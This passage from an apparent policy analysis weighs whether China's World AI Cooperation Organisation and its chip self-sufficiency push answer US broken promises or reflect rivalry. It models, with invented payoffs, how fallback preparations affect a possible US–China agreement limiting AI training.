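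The official explanations of WAICO do not mention broken promises. CGTN (2026), reporting on a government press conference that June, presented the organisation as a step towards multilateralism and a response to developing countries that want to close the AI gap. Guo spoke in November of sharing AI's benefits and building fair governance. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese research institute contrasts WAICO with an American approach based on export controls and exclusive blocs. This is the closest thing to a complaint about Washington, but it is about exclusion rather than broken promises. A country can restrict exports without having promised not to, and China would want its own chips in either case.

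The dates do not suggest a response to a particular breach either.

| Step towards WAICO | US actions around that time |
|---|---|
| China proposes it, 26 July 2025 | Trump publishes a plan for winning the AI race three days earlier |
| 29 countries sign, 16 July 2026 | Trump orders the exit from 66 international bodies six months earlier |
| China ratifies, 6 November 2026 | Trump and Xi extend their trade truce about six weeks earlier |

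Of China's steps, its proposal for WAICO came soonest after an American action. But that action was an announcement about competition, made only three days earlier, and China can hardly have designed an organisation in that time. The US mass exit of January 2026 came after the proposal, so it can at most have encouraged more countries to join.

China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, before the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement existed, so the fund was not a response to the United States leaving them. American export controls later made China's effort to make chips more urgent. China's fastest countermeasures, such as the mineral controls of October 2025, also followed new American restrictions rather than withdrawals from agreements.

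This evidence suggests that China broadly wants to be safe from American pressure, and that distrust of American promises is at most one part of that motive. Private discussions could show that distrust plays a larger role. But if rivalry is the main motive, China would continue building chips and seeking partners even if the next three presidents kept every agreement they inherited. American negotiators would then be wrong to treat these efforts as a measure of US credibility.

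### Whether a fallback weakens an agreement

Preparing for an agreement to fail can damage it, because the preparations can look like a plan to leave. Fu Cong made that charge against the United States over its missile preparations in 2019. If China filled new data centres with Huawei chips during a pause in training, American officials might reach the same conclusion and leave first. They would also know that these preparations would reduce the harm to China if it broke the agreement itself.

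The reply is that a state able to survive an exit can afford to sign. Suppose, in another invented example, that China gains 30 from an agreement if the United States stays and loses 90 if it leaves, with probability *p*. Signing is worthwhile if

30(1 − *p*) − 90*p* > 0

which means that *p* must be below 25%. Now suppose China spends 5 on a fallback that cuts its loss from an exit to 30:

30(1 − *p*) − 30*p* − 5 > 0

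With the fallback, China can accept any chance of a US exit (*p*) below about 42%. If the chance is 30%, it would sign only with the fallback.

However, this assumes that the fallback leaves *p* unchanged. If *p* starts at 20%, China expects to gain 6 without the fallback and 13 with it. If American suspicion of the fallback then raises *p* above about 32%, China would have done better without it. So whether a hedge is worthwhile depends partly on how threatening it looks to the US. Training courses in Ethiopia are unlikely to alarm Washington, but a large stock of unused AI chips would, because China could use them to start a training run on the day the agreement ended.

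The two governments could reduce that suspicion by listing in the agreement the preparations each side may make. For example, the agreement could let China keep developing better chips while requiring both countries to report new data centres above a certain size. The United States would need similar permission, since it is unlikely to stop building data centres or give up its chip controls before it sees whether China complies.

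The reply also applies better to some agreements than to others. China has managed without the United States in the Paris Agreement, but it is much less able to cope with an American exit from a limit on AI training. Chinese models have stayed close to American ones despite the chip shortage, but on Epoch's figures Huawei will produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. If the limit ended that year, American companies could expand their training much faster than Chinese ones.
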